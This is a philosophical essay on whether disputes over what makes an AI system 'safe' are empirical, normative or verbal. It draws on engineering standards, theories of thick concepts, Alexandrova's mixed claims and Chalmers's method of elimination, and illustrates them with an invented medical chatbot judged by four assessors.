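# Whether disagreements about what makes an AI system safe are empirical or normative

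## What does it mean to call an AI system safe?

AI safety is the field of research and policy concerned with keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. People in the field test systems before release, estimate what could go wrong, and advise companies and governments on whether a system is fit to use. They often disagree about whether a system is safe, and outsiders have trouble telling why. The assessors may hold different beliefs about what the system does. They may agree about that but disagree about how much danger is acceptable. Or they may mean different things by "safe". More testing can settle a disagreement about what a system does, but it is much less clear how it can help when people already agree on the results.

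A safety claim is a statement that a given system is safe when used in a given setting. Engineers made such claims about machinery and power plants long before anyone made them about AI, and they have a standard account of what such a claim means.

### The engineering definition

In *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), William Lowrance wrote: "A thing is safe if its risks are judged to be acceptable." Mitcham's encyclopedia entry *Risk and Safety* calls his analysis influential, and technical standards define safety in similar terms. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC jointly publish Guide 51 for committees that draft safety standards. Its first edition defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", a phrase taken from a general glossary of 1986. The third edition, *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), has "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" and treats "tolerable" and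 "acceptable" as synonyms. IEC (2022) gives nearly the same definition in its overview of IEC 61508, the standard for protective systems that run on electronics and software, such as railway signalling and emergency shut-down systems. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes this as a dominant definition, especially in industry, but far from the only one.

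Under this definition, something safe can still hurt somebody. ISO/IEC say it is a common misunderstanding that "safe" means protected from all hazards, since every product carries some risk. They advise drafters not to use "safe" or "safety" as an adjective wherever they can name the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet" and "slip resistant floor-covering" rather than "safe floor-covering".

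Mitcham reports two early objections to the definition. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger objected in 1983 that a judgement of acceptability counts only if it rests on adequate knowledge. People do not make a thing safe by accepting a danger nobody told them about. Langdon Winner objected in 1986 that the definition replaces a clear goal, getting rid of workplace dangers, with weighing and comparing on which there is no simple consensus. Winner is right about the weighing, but no ladder or car would meet a goal of no danger at all, so some weighing has to happen whether or not the definition mentions it.

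In ordinary speech, an acceptable risk is also not always a safe one. A patient with a failing heart may sensibly accept an operation that kills one patient in five, but nobody would call the operation safe. So "acceptable" must mean something narrower here than "worth it, all things considered", and the standards don't specify how much narrower. ISO/IEC even list cost effectiveness and suitability for purpose among the factors that can help determine the tolerable level of risk.

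### Five things to fill in

Nobody can apply the definition of safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" to a real system without first filling in many details.

ISO/IEC count injury or damage to people's health and damage to property or the environment as harms. *Definitions and Terminology*, a glossary of system-safety terms, lists the same three and adds any other loss that regulation or stakeholders consider deleterious, which could include almost anything. This last category matters a great deal for AI. Fearnley and Habli describe how writers on AI now apply "safe" to systemic injustice, human extinction and users' emotional wellbeing, and rival proposals for defining the word differ on which harms to include.

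Safety also depends on the setting. According to *Definitions and Terminology*, engineers, strictly speaking, assess a system's behaviour in given circumstances. ISO/IEC require drafters to consider both the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", including what children and elderly people will predictably do with a product. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of a robot that spills water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the house of a person who needs assistance.

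ISO/IEC defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to a hazard, how often something then goes wrong, and whether they can still escape or limit the damage. Engineers can't always put a number on it. Hansson (2006) points out in *Safe Design* that designers also guard against eventualities to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. In such cases, they can only give a wide range or state that the probability is unknown.

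The threshold is the level of risk above which a system no longer counts as safe. ISO/IEC tie it to "the current values of society" and want it reviewed as technology and knowledge improve. In a vocabulary entry on the safety of one class of electrical systems, IEC add that people should define intolerable risk case by case. The protection a system needs depends on this threshold. IEC 61508 grades protective functions on four levels by how much they reduce a risk. In IEC's worked example, an unprotected plant kills one person about every ten years, and a protective function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 stretches the interval to about 800 years. That function belongs to level 1, the lowest, which covers factors between 10 and 100. If society tolerated only one death in 8,000 years, the same plant would need a factor of 800, which falls in level 2. Engineers can calculate the level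 they need only after somebody has decided how much risk is tolerable.

The last element is the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be before anyone treats the system as meeting the threshold. The official definition doesn't mention this standard, but anyone applying the definition needs one. In transport and energy, developers write a safety case, which Fearnley and Habli describe as a structured argument, with explicit evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a particular context. Someone still has to decide how good that argument must be. Some philosophers would make the standard of proof part of the concept of safety. An essay in the thesis *Safety and decision-making* argues that achieving safety means reducing uncertainty as well as risk, because common engineering principles make no sense otherwise.

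Put together, the definition becomes a formula with five slots:

**System S is safe in setting C if, for every harm h that counts, the risk of h from S in C is below the threshold for h, shown to standard of proof e.**

The first part of the formula is about the system, but the last few words are about what people know. A system that nobody has tested may well be below every threshold, and so harmless enough, but nobody is entitled to say so. An assessor who finds the evidence too thin should therefore say "not shown to be safe" rather than "unsafe".

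Evidence determines the probability of harm, so far as anything does. Someone has to choose the threshold, because no experiment can reveal how many injuries are acceptable, although facts such as what competing products achieve and what a further reduction would cost should inform the choice. Someone also has to choose the standard of proof, and that decision about how much doubt to accept involves values. The other parts of a safety claim mix facts and choices. Whether a chatbot makes its users dependent on it is a factual question, but someone has to decide whether dependence counts as a harm. Similarly, how people will use a product is a factual question, but someone has to choose which of those uses its maker must answer for.

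Engineers and scientists have long wanted to separate estimating risk from deciding whether it is acceptable. ISO/IEC separate risk analysis, which identifies hazards and estimates risks, from risk evaluation, which compares the estimate with the tolerable level. Harold Davis wrote in *Public safety*, a September 1976 *Physics Today* editorial about Lowrance's book, that scientists and engineers can only measure or estimate risk, and that the public or its representatives must decide whether it is acceptable. This division is sound but incomplete, because it lets the public decide only how much risk is tolerable. Somebody has already chosen which harms to look for and which settings to test before the scientist produces an estimate.

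### One chatbot, four verdicts

*Science of Safe AI*, a workshop report, found no single concise definition of safety in use for AI. People who work on robots and aircraft can often specify the states that a machine must never enter. For chatbots and treatment recommendations, according to the report, safety is less well defined and its interpretation depends on context. A chatbot that gives medical advice is therefore a good test case for the formula.

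This example and its figures are invented. A company has built a chatbot that advises people on their symptoms. Testers run 20,000 conversations with it and find dangerous advice in 6 of them, or 3 in 10,000, such as telling someone with crushing chest pain to sleep it off. Because chance can easily affect such a small count, the testers also report one-sided 95% bounds of about 1.3 and 5.9 in 10,000. If the true rate were 5.9, a test of this size would find six or fewer conversations with dangerous advice only about one time in twenty, and if it were 1.3, the test would find six or more equally rarely. A telephone line staffed by nurses gives dangerous advice in 5 of every 10,000 calls. The testers also mark 40 other conversations in which the chatbot fostered an unhealthy dependence on itself.

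Four assessors read the same file.

| Assessor | Harms counted | Figure used (per 10,000) | Limit (per 10,000) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dangerous advice | 3, the point estimate | 5, the nurses' rate | Safe |
| B | Dangerous advice and unhealthy dependence | 23, the point estimate | 5 | Unsafe |
| C | Dangerous advice | 5.9, the upper bound | 5 | Not shown safe |
| D | Dangerous advice | 3, the point estimate | 1 | Unsafe |

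Everyone in the table accepts the same observations. A and B differ on which harms count, A and C on the standard of proof, and A and D on the threshold. Further testing would also affect their verdicts differently. If the testers ran another 20,000 conversations and the rate of dangerous advice held, they would have 12 cases in 40,000. The upper bound would fall to about 4.9 in 10,000, and C would agree with A. D's verdict would not change, because even the lower bound from the original test was above D's limit, and more data at the same rate would only make D more certain.

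The four also share some shortcuts. They treat the rate of dangerous advice as if it were the risk, although a user may ignore bad advice or get a second opinion in time, and some bad advice is far worse than the rest. They also count per conversation. If the chatbot holds a million conversations a day and the nurses take 2,000 calls, the chatbot gives 300 dangerous answers a day and the nurses give one, which makes A's comparison look weaker. B's sum is also questionable, because it counts a case of dependence as equal to a dangerous answer. *Definitions and Terminology* offers the alternative of listing different kinds of harm separately, without presuming that they can be added up. The formula works that way too. B would then report 3 in 10,000 for dangerous advice and 20 in 10,000 for dependence, and would have to find a separate limit for dependence without help from the nurses' record.

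### Three kinds of disagreement

An empirical disagreement is about past, present or future facts, including causes. A normative disagreement is about what is good or acceptable, or what should be done. A conceptual disagreement is about what a word means or which concept it should express.

The example is constructed so that the assessors have no empirical disagreement. Someone who thought the test conversations were tamer than those of real patients would disagree empirically with all four assessors. A and D most likely disagree normatively, since D thinks that 3 in 10,000 is too many and A does not. A and C may not disagree about the chatbot at all, because "the best estimate is below the limit" and "the test does not establish that the rate is below the limit" are both true. They disagree about whether to release the chatbot or keep testing, which is a normative question.

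The disagreement between A and B is harder to classify. A may think that dependence on a chatbot is not a serious harm, in which case their disagreement is normative. Or A may find it as worrying as B does, and would hold back the release because of it, but doesn't count it as a safety issue. Then their disagreement is conceptual, and it may make no difference to what happens to the chatbot. The verdicts "safe" and "unsafe" are the same in both cases, so knowing the verdicts, or even the slot in which two assessors differ, is not enough to identify the kind of disagreement.

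A, B, C and D agreed on the count of dangerous answers without agreeing on what "safe" means, and a chatbot that gave dangerous advice in every tenth conversation would fail all four of their standards. These points count against the definition-first view, which holds that people must settle the meaning of "safe" before they can resolve any empirical disagreement about safety. If that view is correct, much current testing is premature, and the four assessors should stop testing and agree on a definition. *Science of Safe AI* roughly follows this order in its research agenda, which starts with finding a suitable definition of safety for the given application and then turns to designing and checking systems. Does evidence always have to wait for a definition, only when the figures fall between rival thresholds, or never?

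## Is "safe" a word for facts, for values or for both?

The five-slot formula for safety claims divides tasks between people who measure and people who decide. That works only if the factual part of "safe" can be separated from the part that depends on values, and risk researchers have argued for decades about whether it can.

### Measured, constructed or thick

The *Final Report Summary* (CORDIS) for PHIL-RISK, an EU-funded project on the philosophy of risk, describes two camps of risk researchers. One camp treats risk as an objective property of the world, so that a bridge either is or isn't safe to cross, whatever anyone believes. These researchers usually measure risk as an expected value, multiplying the severity of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, calls this the standard meaning of "risk" in professional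 risk analysis. A good argument for this measure is that when many independent events have the same chance of causing harm, the average harm comes out close to the expected value, so people who always pick the option with the lowest expected harm will do the least harm in the long run.

Members of the other camp hold that risk is a social construction. The psychologist Paul Slovic wrote in 1999 that "danger is real, but risk is socially constructed". People disagree about what counts as a risk and how serious it is, both across cultures and often within one. Risk researchers still argue about the idea, and a guest on a University of Stavanger podcast (2025) listed it among the issues people in the field often discuss.

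"Socially constructed" can mean several things, though. Money exists only because people treat certain objects as money. Nobody could have had the concept of a quark without centuries of physics, but quarks would exist even if nobody had thought of them. The evidence about cultures suggests that the concept of risk has a social history too, but it doesn't show that risk exists only because people believe in it. A novice who tries to climb K2 is likely to die however his culture classifies mountains. Slovic's own reason for calling risk socially constructed was that risk assessors mix science with psychological, social and political judgement. But politics and wishful thinking may also influence oil companies' estimates of their reserves, and there is still a fact about how much oil is in the ground.

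The philosopher Niklas Möller rejected the choice between these camps in his 2009 doctoral thesis at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, and later in the project that CORDIS describes. He argued that risk and safety are thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. Bernard Williams introduced the term in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Williams thought that facts about the world guide how people apply a thick concept, and that the concept often gives them a reason to act. Someone who calls an act cruel describes it and gives a reason against it. Thin words such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate without describing much, so calling an act good doesn't tell us whether it was a gift or a rebuke.

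"Safe" looks thick by this test. Someone who calls a ladder safe says that it is unlikely to do serious harm and recommends it for that reason. This doesn't make safety a matter of opinion. Several leading defenders of thick concepts, including John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy, believe that there are objective moral truths and would say that a claim can evaluate something and still be true.

### Values in the size of a risk

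Few people now deny that deciding whether a risk is acceptable involves values. Möller made the more controversial claim that the earlier step of estimating how large the risk is involves them too. If he is right, the estimate a scientist gives a decision-maker already contains value judgements.

He contrasts risk with body mass index, which is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Doctors typically consider an index above 25 bad for health. People dispute that, but the dispute doesn't change anyone's index. Risk would work the same way if analysts could calculate it before making any value judgments.

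To calculate an expected value, analysts have to compare harms. Nearly everyone agrees that a death is worse than a broken leg and a broken leg is worse than a bruise, but analysts also have to decide how many broken legs are as bad as one death, and no measurement can settle that. They often avoid the problem by counting only deaths, which is itself a decision about what matters.

Analysts also have to decide which events to count. Suppose driving between two cities kills more people than flying, but many of the one-car crashes are suicides. Driving looks safer if analysts leave the suicides out, and counting them seems wrong, although the physical harm is the same.

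Judgments about safety also have to consider who bears the harm. Some countries put cables along roads to stop vehicles from leaving them. The cables can be very dangerous to motorcyclists, but they save many people in cars, and because there are far more cars, they reduce the expected harm overall. Möller noted that Norway had banned the cables while Sweden was putting up more of them.

Even the standard way of measuring risk, which is to multiply each possible harm by its probability and add the results, is open to question. In another of Möller's examples, medicine A has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people and otherwise kills nobody, while medicine B is equally likely to kill 30 people or nobody. The expected number of deaths is 10 for A and 15 for B, so A is less risky by this measure. But someone who will make this choice only once can't rely on the results averaging out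 over many choices, and may reasonably call B safer because it can't kill more than 30.

Defenders of measurement have a decent reply to most of this, which is that analysts can report deaths and injuries separately, give figures with and without suicides, break the results down by group and publish the whole range of outcomes. Each of those figures is as factual as a body mass index. But nobody can tell from twenty such figures which of two roads is safer, which is usually what the person who commissioned the analysis wanted to know. Analysts also can't report every possible breakdown, so they have to judge which ones matter.

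Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues found in 1978 that people's readiness to accept a risk depends on, among other things, whether they run it voluntarily and how much control they have. Möller thinks voluntariness affects whether a risk is acceptable but not how large it is, and that control matters only through its effect on the probability of harm. If an excellent crew ran a nuclear plant largely by hand, people would have more control over it than over an automated plant, but it would be less safe because people can't adjust it as fast as an automatic system can.

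### Two bridges

In *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006), Möller, Hansson and Martin Peterson argued that safety requires more than low expected harm, because it also depends on how well the odds are known. Möller had defended the same idea in the thesis *Safety and decision-making*, and he later illustrated it with two old wooden bridges in a jungle. Villagers tell a traveller that a bridge like the first has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking. A team of scientists carefully examines the second and puts its chance at 1 in 5,000. The traveller may reasonably prefer the second bridge, although its stated chance of breaking is higher.

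Hansson argues that because experts have made mistakes before, the possibility that they are wrong again may be the largest part of the risk for a non-expert. A non-expert who still worries after hearing an exact probability is therefore not necessarily being irrational.

Bayesians, who express all uncertainty as probability, can explain the traveller's choice without adding anything to the concept of safety. If she distrusts the villagers, she doesn't fully believe their figure. Suppose she thinks there is a 99% chance that the bridge breaks one time in 10,000, and a 1% chance that the villagers are badly wrong and it breaks one time in ten. Her own probability is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 1 in 900, which is much worse than 1 in 5,000.

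That solves the puzzle, but the 1% and the one in ten are guesses. Hansson also objects that real people can't maintain a web of probabilities for everything they believe. They treat many uncertain beliefs as settled and reopen them when the stakes go up. A man who has checked a revolver will say he knows it is empty, but he will stop treating that as settled if somebody points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger. Theorists who want to measure uncertainty separately from probability haven't agreed on how. Some give a range, such as "between 5% and 20%", and others assign a degree of reliability to each possible probability.

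Making uncertainty part of safety is awkward because a system could then become safer without changing. The first bridge would become safer if scientists inspected it and confirmed the villagers' figure, and the medical chatbot would become safer if testers ran more conversations and got the same results. It is clearer to use "safe" to describe the system and account for uncertainty in the standard of proof. Möller and his co-authors are still right that a traveller deciding whether to cross needs to know both how safe the bridge is and how uncertain that estimate is.

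### Can anyone take "safe" apart?

Philosophers disagree about how description and evaluation combine in thick concepts. Separabilists think that they are distinct components that can be separated, at least in principle. Inseparabilists, including Williams, Dancy and Möller, think that they form a single whole.

The best-known argument for inseparability is McDowell's. Imagine an outsider who tries to learn a community's moral word, such as "lewd", without sharing, even in imagination, the sexual morality behind it. She can memorise everything the community has called lewd, but to master the word she must also apply it correctly to things that nobody has classified yet. McDowell thought that she couldn't, because only someone who grasps why the community objects to these things can see what they have in common. If a neutral description picked out exactly the same things, she could use it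 to get every new case right, so McDowell concluded that no such description need exist.

The same story works fairly well for "safe". Suppose a newcomer has learned the word from ladders, boilers and machine guards, and has concluded that safe things seldom cut, crush or burn people. Then she hears some people call a chatbot unsafe because it makes lonely users dependent on it, which her description gave her no reason to expect. She would have done better if she had understood that people use the word to say which things they needn't protect each other from. However, McDowell's outsider is trying to join a community that already agrees on how to use its word. People who talk about AI don't agree on whether dependence is a safety issue, so there isn't yet a shared usage for the newcomer to predict.

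The separabilists Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka accept that the outsider would fail but deny that this makes the components inseparable. Their example is "distributively just". On their analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, someone who calls a distribution just means that it is good and that it has certain properties that make any distribution good. The word doesn't specify those properties, so an outsider who knows only that it applies to distributions can't tell which ones are just without knowing which properties the community thinks make a distribution good. But the word's meaning still consists of a description and the thin concept "good".

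On the same pattern, calling a thing "safe" would mean roughly that it is acceptable, and that it has certain properties, related to the harm it might cause, that make anything with them acceptable in that respect. A newcomer couldn't work out those properties from the word alone, but if someone told her what they were, she could look for them.

Elstein and Hurka describe a second pattern, for words such as "courageous", in which the description itself contains a further evaluation. A courageous person accepts a risk of harm for the sake of goods greater than that harm, so nobody can identify even the general type of act without knowing what counts as good. "Safe" probably fits this pattern, since calling something a harm is already an evaluation.

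Pekka Väyrynen, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, doubts that the overall praise or blame is part of a thick word's meaning. He thinks speakers convey it by using the word. Part of his evidence is that people who reject the sexual morality behind "chaste" don't want to say that Isolde is chaste, but are equally reluctant to say that she isn't or to ask whether she is. If the praise were simply part of what "Isolde is chaste" states, they should have no trouble denying it. Philosophers on the other side point out that it sounds contradictory to call an act cruel and add that it was not bad in any way for being cruel, which is easy to explain if "bad" is part of the meaning of "cruel".

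"Safe" fits Väyrynen's account better than "cruel" does. A saboteur can admit that a factory's new boiler is safe and, without contradicting himself, see nothing good about that. But to tell that the boiler is safe, he still needs some view of which harms count and how much risk is too much. Väyrynen's account allows a word's meaning to include embedded evaluations like these. So even if "safe" isn't a word of praise, people who test for safety still need a source for these value judgements.

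### Mixed claims

Scientists who study well-being have faced this problem for longer than people who test AI systems. They make claims such as "long commutes are associated with lower well-being", which Anna Alexandrova calls mixed claims in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*. A mixed claim is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement.

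Well-being meets the second condition because psychologists define it as happiness, satisfaction with life or flourishing, and each definition implies a view about what makes a life go well. The definition also limits what they can find, since psychologists who measure well-being by asking people how satisfied they are can't discover that a constant complainer's life is going well. "Extra training made this chatbot safer" is a mixed claim too. Neither more data nor a different standard of proof would remove the values from it, because they are part of what the researchers are measuring.

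The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought in 1961 that scientists could avoid such claims. He distinguished appraising, which means endorsing an ideal and judging whether something lives up to it, from estimating, which means judging how far something has the features the ideal specifies. He wanted scientists only to estimate. Alexandrova suggests they could do this by putting the value judgement after an "if". A tester could say, "If a chatbot is safe when it gives dangerous advice in fewer than 5 of every 10,000 conversations, this one is safe." Someone who wants a limit of 1 in 10,000 could still accept that sentence.

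Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose the definition that comes after the "if". Ordinary usage doesn't settle the choice, because ordinary speakers disagree. Scientists can't try every definition, because there are too many, and choosing the plausible ones takes a value judgement. She also rejects leaving the choice to philosophers or democratic bodies while scientists do the measuring. Value questions keep coming up throughout a study, down to small decisions about how to collect the data, and scientists often know things that help to answer them. For example, developmental psychologists consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being because they have seen what growing up in an institution does to orphans.

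People who test chatbots are in a similar position. They have to grade every conversation, and eventually they will see one that the grading instructions don't cover, such as a chatbot telling a user to wait until morning with a pain that is probably indigestion. Testers who have read thousands of conversations may also be the first to notice that users are becoming dependent on the chatbot, and the first to think this should count as a harm.

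*Values in Science*, a critical discussion of mixed claims, discusses whether researchers lose knowledge when they restate these claims as conditionals. In safety testing they seem to lose little, if testers pass on what they learn. A tester can report the indigestion answer as a borderline case, give her opinion and let somebody else decide how to count it, but only if she notices that it could be counted in more than one way.

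Alexandrova calls the failure to notice value presuppositions "inattention". She reports that a UK Treasury economist told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" The other danger she names is "imposition", in which scientists build in a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. She proposes three rules to guard against both: unearth the value presuppositions in methods and measures, check whether they are invariant to disagreements, and consult the relevant parties.

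For the medical chatbot, the first rule would mean publishing the grading instructions along with the results. Testers could apply the second by swapping one disputed standard for another and checking whether the verdict changes, as it did among the four assessors. The people to consult would then include patients, who are harmed by bad advice, and doctors, who see its results. In her post *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova writes that the legitimacy of such a science depends on making value judgements openly, involving the relevant parties and attending to conflicts, not on getting well-being "right".

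### Who measures and who decides

If the factual and evaluative parts of "safe" can be separated, deciders can choose the harms, settings and limits, and measurers can find out whether a system stays within them. Anyone who dislikes the verdict can then tell whether to challenge the measurements or the choices. Elstein and Hurka's analysis separates the two parts enough for this division of work. Measurers can't work out the right limits from the word "safe", but the deciders can write them down.

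If the factual and evaluative parts of "safe" don't separate, no list written by the people who decide what counts as unsafe will cover everything that people would call unsafe. Those who measure safety will have to use their own understanding of the word's purpose in new cases. People will then disagree about where measuring stops and deciding starts. A company may see the grading of an odd conversation as a technical matter while its critics see a value judgement, and they can't settle this by appealing to a value-free definition of safety. The project that CORDIS describes concluded that the evaluative side of risk doesn't threaten its objective side, but that risk analysts need more deliberate methods.

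Developers and regulators can avoid part of the problem by defining a pass in neutral terms for one version of a test, much as doctors define body mass index, and revising the definition when testers find a harm that it leaves out. Inseparabilists have no reason to object, since their claim is about the ordinary word, not technical terms. But Möller's warning about technical definitions of risk also applies here. When people ask which option is safest, experts don't answer their question if they use the same words with a different meaning. A patient who asks whether the chatbot is safe may care about a harm that the test didn't cover, and she can't learn anything about that harm from a pass.

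## How can a dispute about the word be told from a dispute about the system?

A patient who calls the medical chatbot unsafe and an engineer who calls it safe may disagree about the chatbot or only about the word. Asking them which it is doesn't help much, because people arguing about a word usually believe they are arguing about the thing. *Verbal Disputes* (2011), by the philosopher David Chalmers, proposes a way to check that works even when nobody can define the word.

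### The man and the squirrel

Chalmers starts from a story in William James's *Pragmatism* (1907). A man walks quickly round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, so that the trunk always stays between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James answered that it depends on what they mean by "going round", and that once they make the distinction "there is no occasion for any farther dispute". The man does go round the squirrel if that means passing north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means getting behind it, because the squirrel's belly faces him the whole time.

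Even in a verbal dispute, the two sides can contradict each other, and one of them can be wrong. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, repeats an example of Brendan Balcerak Jackson's in which an American says that more than seven billion people live on earth and a German answers that there are far fewer. The German thinks that "billion" means a million million, as "Billion" does in German. Both intend the ordinary English meaning, so they contradict each other and the German is wrong, but they don't disagree about how many people there are. Two engineers could be in the same position if both meant to use "safe" as ISO/IEC do, but one wrongly believed that ISO/IEC require freedom from all hazards.

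These cases also fit Chalmers's definition, on which a dispute over a sentence is broadly verbal when the parties disagree about what some expression in it means and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. Cohnitz objects that young children use words competently before they can form beliefs about what words mean, so not every such dispute can come from rival beliefs about meaning. Chalmers also offers a rougher test that avoids this problem. A dispute is verbal if the parties would agree about the sentence once they agreed about the meaning. According to his slides *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, people who agree on what "planet" means will agree about whether Pluto is one, but they can agree on what "killed" means and still argue about whether Oswald killed Kennedy.

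Many disputes are only partly verbal. According to *The verbal dispute about verbal disputes*, a thesis from the University of St Andrews, the term "verbal dispute" covers two things, talking past each other and not really disagreeing. Two assessors can easily do one without the other. For example, they may mean different things by "safe" and still disagree about whether to release the chatbot.

Whether a dispute is verbal also depends on who is having it. James's bystanders agreed about how the man and the squirrel moved. If they had agreed that the man went round some animal, but one of them thought it was a mouse, the sentence "The man went round the squirrel" would have started a factual dispute. So we can't call "Is this chatbot safe?" a verbal question in general, though it may be one for two particular people, given what they already agree on.

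### Banning the word

The obvious remedy is to ask both sides for definitions, but people often use a word perfectly well without being able to define it. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, although he knows that it has lungs and warm blood. He and the biologist Linnaeus needn't disagree about anything except the word, and neither of them needs a clear definition of "fish". Chalmers's method of elimination therefore asks for less than a definition:

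1. Ban the disputed word, along with any words that both sides accept as synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and not merely because of its wording.
3. Ask whether settling that disagreement would at least partly settle the original one.

If the parties can express part of their disagreement in a sentence that avoids the disputed word, their dispute isn't wholly verbal, and they can argue about that sentence instead. If they can't tell whether the new dispute is verbal, they ban its key word too and try again. If they can't find such a sentence, the original dispute was verbal, except when the disputed word is as basic as "ought".

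If people are barred from saying "killed", they can still argue about whether Oswald fired the shots. They will struggle to find a comparable disagreement about Pluto if they are barred from saying "planet". They may still disagree about whether astronomers should use words in whatever way helps science most, but Chalmers doesn't count this disagreement because settling it would only settle how to use "planet".

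Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Taboo Your Words* (2008) describes much the same technique. Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. When they stop using "sound", Albert says that the tree generates acoustic vibrations and Barry says that it generates no auditory experiences, and both claims can be true. If they start arguing about "acoustic vibrations", they can replace that term with "pressure waves in a material medium".

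### The four assessors without "safe"

To try the method on the four assessors of the medical chatbot, suppose for now that each wants the company to release the chatbot only if it meets their own standard.

| Pair | Their verdicts | What they disagree about without the word |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Safe; unsafe | Whether users' dependence is a reason to hold the chatbot back |
| A and C | Safe; not shown safe | Whether to release it before anyone has shown that the error rate is below 5 in 10,000 |
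| A and D | Safe; unsafe | Whether 3 dangerous answers in 10,000 are too many |
| B and C | Unsafe; not shown safe | Whether to release it if another 20,000 conversations go the same way |
| B and D | Unsafe; unsafe | Whether to release it if the company cures the dependence problem |
| C and D | Not shown safe; unsafe | Whether to release it if another 20,000 conversations go the same way |

Neither A nor C knows the true error rate. If they learned that it was below 5 in 10,000, C would support the release, as A does. If they learned that it was higher, A would oppose the release. Someone who shared A's standard but thought the test conversations were too easy would have a purely factual dispute with A. Even without the word "safe", they would disagree about what happens when real patients use the chatbot, and they could run a trial to find out.

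B, C and D all oppose releasing the chatbot today, but only C is waiting for more tests. Asking what would change their minds therefore distinguishes C from the other two, while asking "Should the company release it?" doesn't.

B and D both call the chatbot unsafe, but they want different changes. B wants the company to stop the chatbot from fostering dependence, while D wants fewer dangerous answers, so D would still object if the company did what B asked. Chalmers notes that people can agree on a sentence only because they mean different things by it, and this is roughly what has happened here.

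If we no longer assume that the assessors would release whatever they call safe, A might also hold the chatbot back over the dependence and only decline to call that a safety issue. A and B would then disagree only about the word. D might say, "Release it, since many patients have nobody else to ask, but don't call it safe." D would then be like the heart patient who accepts a dangerous operation, and would agree with A about the release if A would release it too.

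Chalmers found the same thing in the dispute over whether people have free will if earlier causes determine everything they do. Some philosophers disagree about whether anyone would then be morally responsible. Others agree about how much responsibility people would have, and differ only over whether that is enough to call them free.

### Safe-1 and safe-2

When each side can say what it means, Chalmers recommends a shortcut he calls the subscript gambit. The parties replace the disputed word with two new ones. For example, "safe-1" could mean that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than 5 of every 10,000 conversations, and "safe-2" that it gives dangerous advice or fosters unhealthy dependence in fewer than 5 of every 10,000. A and B, who both go by the best estimate, can then agree that the chatbot is safe-1 but not safe-2. Next, they can look for a claim about safe-1 or safe-2 that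 one accepts and the other rejects. A good candidate would be "A chatbot that is safe-1 but not safe-2 is fit for release."

B may accept all this and still insist that safe-2 is what safety really is. Chalmers doesn't see what that would add. B may be making a claim about how most people use the word, which linguists could check, or about people's ordinary concept of safety, which psychologists could study. But once A and B agree about what safe-1 and safe-2 chatbots do, and about how much each property is worth, they would learn nothing more about chatbots by settling which property should be called "safety".

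He considers someone who offers a prize that pays only if the man goes round the squirrel. The answer is then worth money, but people can still find it by agreeing on how to use the words. A dispute about the exact position of a particle is normally pointless too, but if the path of an asteroid heading for the earth depended on that position, nobody could settle the dispute by agreeing on usage.

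### When the word has consequences

Laws and contracts often work like the prize. Chalmers cautions that what counts as "murder" or "marriage" may be in some sense a verbal question and still seriously affect people's lives. In a Monty Python sketch, a customer pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. He and the man behind the desk may be having a verbal dispute about "argument", but they have to settle it to know whether the customer got what he paid for.

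Suppose a hospital's contract promises "a safe chatbot", and the hospital refuses to pay because the chatbot makes some patients dependent on it. If the hospital and the company agree on every figure, and even agree that the dependence is bad for patients, their dispute is verbal. A court can't set the word "safe" aside, because it is in the contract. But lawyers who know the dispute is verbal can bring evidence about what the parties meant by "safe" instead of another 20,000 test conversations. The parties could have avoided the dispute by following ISO/IEC's advice to name the objective instead of calling a product safe, for example by promising fewer than 5 dangerous answers in 10,000 conversations.

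Words also carry associations that no definition removes. Chalmers's examples are "torture" and "terrorism". If a community calls an act torture, its members will judge the act more harshly, whatever distinctions a philosopher has drawn. Inga Vermeulen (2013), in her thesis *Words Matter*, adds "dead". Doctors may agree that a patient's brain has stopped working, but in practice, whether they withdraw life support depends on whether they call the patient dead. Similarly, a patient who sees "safe" on a chatbot's home page may stop double-checking its advice, even if the company explains in a footnote that it means safe-1.

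So people can have good reasons to fight over who may use the word "safe". They are then arguing about what it ought to mean, which Chalmers regards as a substantive question. He reads the astronomers' debate about Pluto the same way. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) treats such disputes as disagreements about which of several competing concepts to use. When people carry on a dispute by using a word in rival ways, it is called metalinguistic negotiation.

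### When the words run out

A and D have dropped "safe" and are arguing about whether the company should release a chatbot that gives 3 dangerous answers in 10,000. If they repeat the method by banning "should", and A then says that releasing it would be permissible while D says that it would be wrong, they have only replaced one moral word with others.

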